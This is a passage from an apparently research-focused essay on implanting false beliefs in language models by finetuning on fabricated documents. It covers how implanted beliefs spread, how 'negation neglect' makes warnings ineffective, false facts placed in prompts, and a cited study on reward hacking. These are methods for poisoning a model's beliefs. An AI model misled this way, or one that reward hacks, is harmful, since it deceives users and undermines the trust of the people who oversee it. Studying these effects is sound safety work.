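The smaller model changed its connected beliefs in all three cases, but it also changed some unrelated ones, so part of the change may not have come from inference. The larger model clearly changed its connected beliefs only for the claim about sums. In the cake experiment, it accepted the false instructions without adjusting its beliefs about their consequences. To change those beliefs too, a fabricator would have to write documents about the consequences.

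The post also reports that training on false facts blurred the distinction between truth and falsehood in general. Before finetuning, the probe gave simple true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than simple false ones in the 8B model. After finetuning on the three false claims, this gap fell to 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67. Training on correct maths problems lowered it to 0.75, nearly as much as the false claims did on average, while training on travel bookings or ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged. Much of the effect could therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text rather than from falsehood itself.

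Implanting a claim may also leave an older association intact. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) finetuned a model on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable behaviour. The model endorsed this view and defended it in debates. But when the researchers then trained it to reward hack, it still began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as models not trained on those documents do. They conclude that the method can create new associations but does not easily override existing ones, even when the model appears to have accepted the new belief.

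### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues found that finetuning a Llama model on fabricated documents changed its beliefs, even though the original model had rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic. People, by contrast, usually discount what a document claims if they recognise it as a forgery. After finetuning, models rated documents about the claim they were trained on as more realistic than before, sometimes more realistic than genuine web pages. The researchers also opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones.

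In 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and their colleagues tested much stronger warnings and named the result "negation neglect". They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They finetuned Qwen3.5-397B on documents that presented a claim as true, with several sentences before and after explaining that it was false.

| How the model encountered the claim | Average belief |
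|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3% |

The effect persisted when a warning came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and when the claims were labelled as fiction. Adding the correct facts, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the statement, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. Belief in the two claims tested this way was 0% and 7%.

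One possible explanation lies in the training data. Every finetuning document that mentioned Sheeran's victory carried a warning, so training never penalised the model for predicting the victory without a warning. Raising the probability of the claim everywhere lowered the loss on these documents as much as raising it only after a warning. An ordinary corpus would also include pages naming Noah Lyles, the real winner, and training on those pages would penalise a model that always predicted Sheeran.

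It is therefore uncertain how far the effect extends to pretraining. In an online discussion, one sceptic pointed out that if it did extend that far, models would struggle to tell that Harry Potter is fictional. One of the researchers replied that this case is hard to interpret because many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. He also recalled a test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence, and belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero.

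These results give reason to doubt that a model could learn the curator's rule and correct for it. The reader of the harvest reports could do so once she knew the cut-off, and Min and colleagues' models could allow for gaps in a record when the prompt explained them. Here, the documents included statements that they were false, but finetuning on them still taught the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues prevented this by finetuning a model on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer believed the claim.

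### False facts in the prompt

Models usually hold a falsehood less firmly when it appears only in the prompt than when they have been finetuned on it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in Qwen3-8B's prompt and compared it with 25 versions they had finetuned, each on 10,000 documents about one such fact. When the original model agreed with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The finetuned versions asserted it as their own knowledge and were better at resisting a user who insisted that reliable sources disagreed.

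The researchers also used a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often in the original model's activations than when it contained no fact. A finetuned version still reacted this way to other false facts, but not to the one in its documents. It was also worse than the original at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river.

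Sutradhar and Roger then tried to train one model to believe any fact they placed in a marked part of the prompt. They finetuned it on documents about false facts, with each document's fact stated in that part. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the model acted on the supplied fact 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. It had apparently learned to trust whatever was in the marked part. But it held these beliefs less firmly than finetuned ones, and was more likely to give way when a user disagreed.

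### What earlier honest training contributes

The difficulty of implanting egregious claims supports part of the recovery position. A fabricator who starts with a model trained on honest text has to overcome what the model has already learned, and 40,000 documents were not always enough to do this for claims such as the inverse cube law. The connections between facts are a reasonable explanation for this resistance, although some of it may be due to how often the true version appeared in the training text. For less familiar or less connected facts, the resistance was often too weak to matter.

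The same experiments can't show that a model trained only on fabricated text would resist a falsehood. Llama, Qwen and PaLM had all learned about the real solar system before anyone gave them false documents. A model trained only on text from a consistent inverse cube world would have learned that Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years, so the false law would agree with everything else it had learned. A truth probe wouldn't reveal that the law was false, because the model's activations would presumably separate true from false according to what the corpus treated as true.

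Fabrication works even on models already trained on real text, so it would probably be easier still from the start of training if the whole corpus were fabricated. It may not be easier with a few false documents in an otherwise accurate corpus, because finetuning gives such documents an unusual advantage. They come last, and they make up about half of the documents at that stage. In a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, the 20 million tokens about cakes would make up only one token in 27,500, and other recipes would keep contradicting them.

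Researchers could test this protection in reverse by pretraining a model on the consistent inverse cube world and then finetuning it on documents that state the real law. If connections protect a belief whether or not it is true, this model should resist Newton's law much as Llama resisted the false law.
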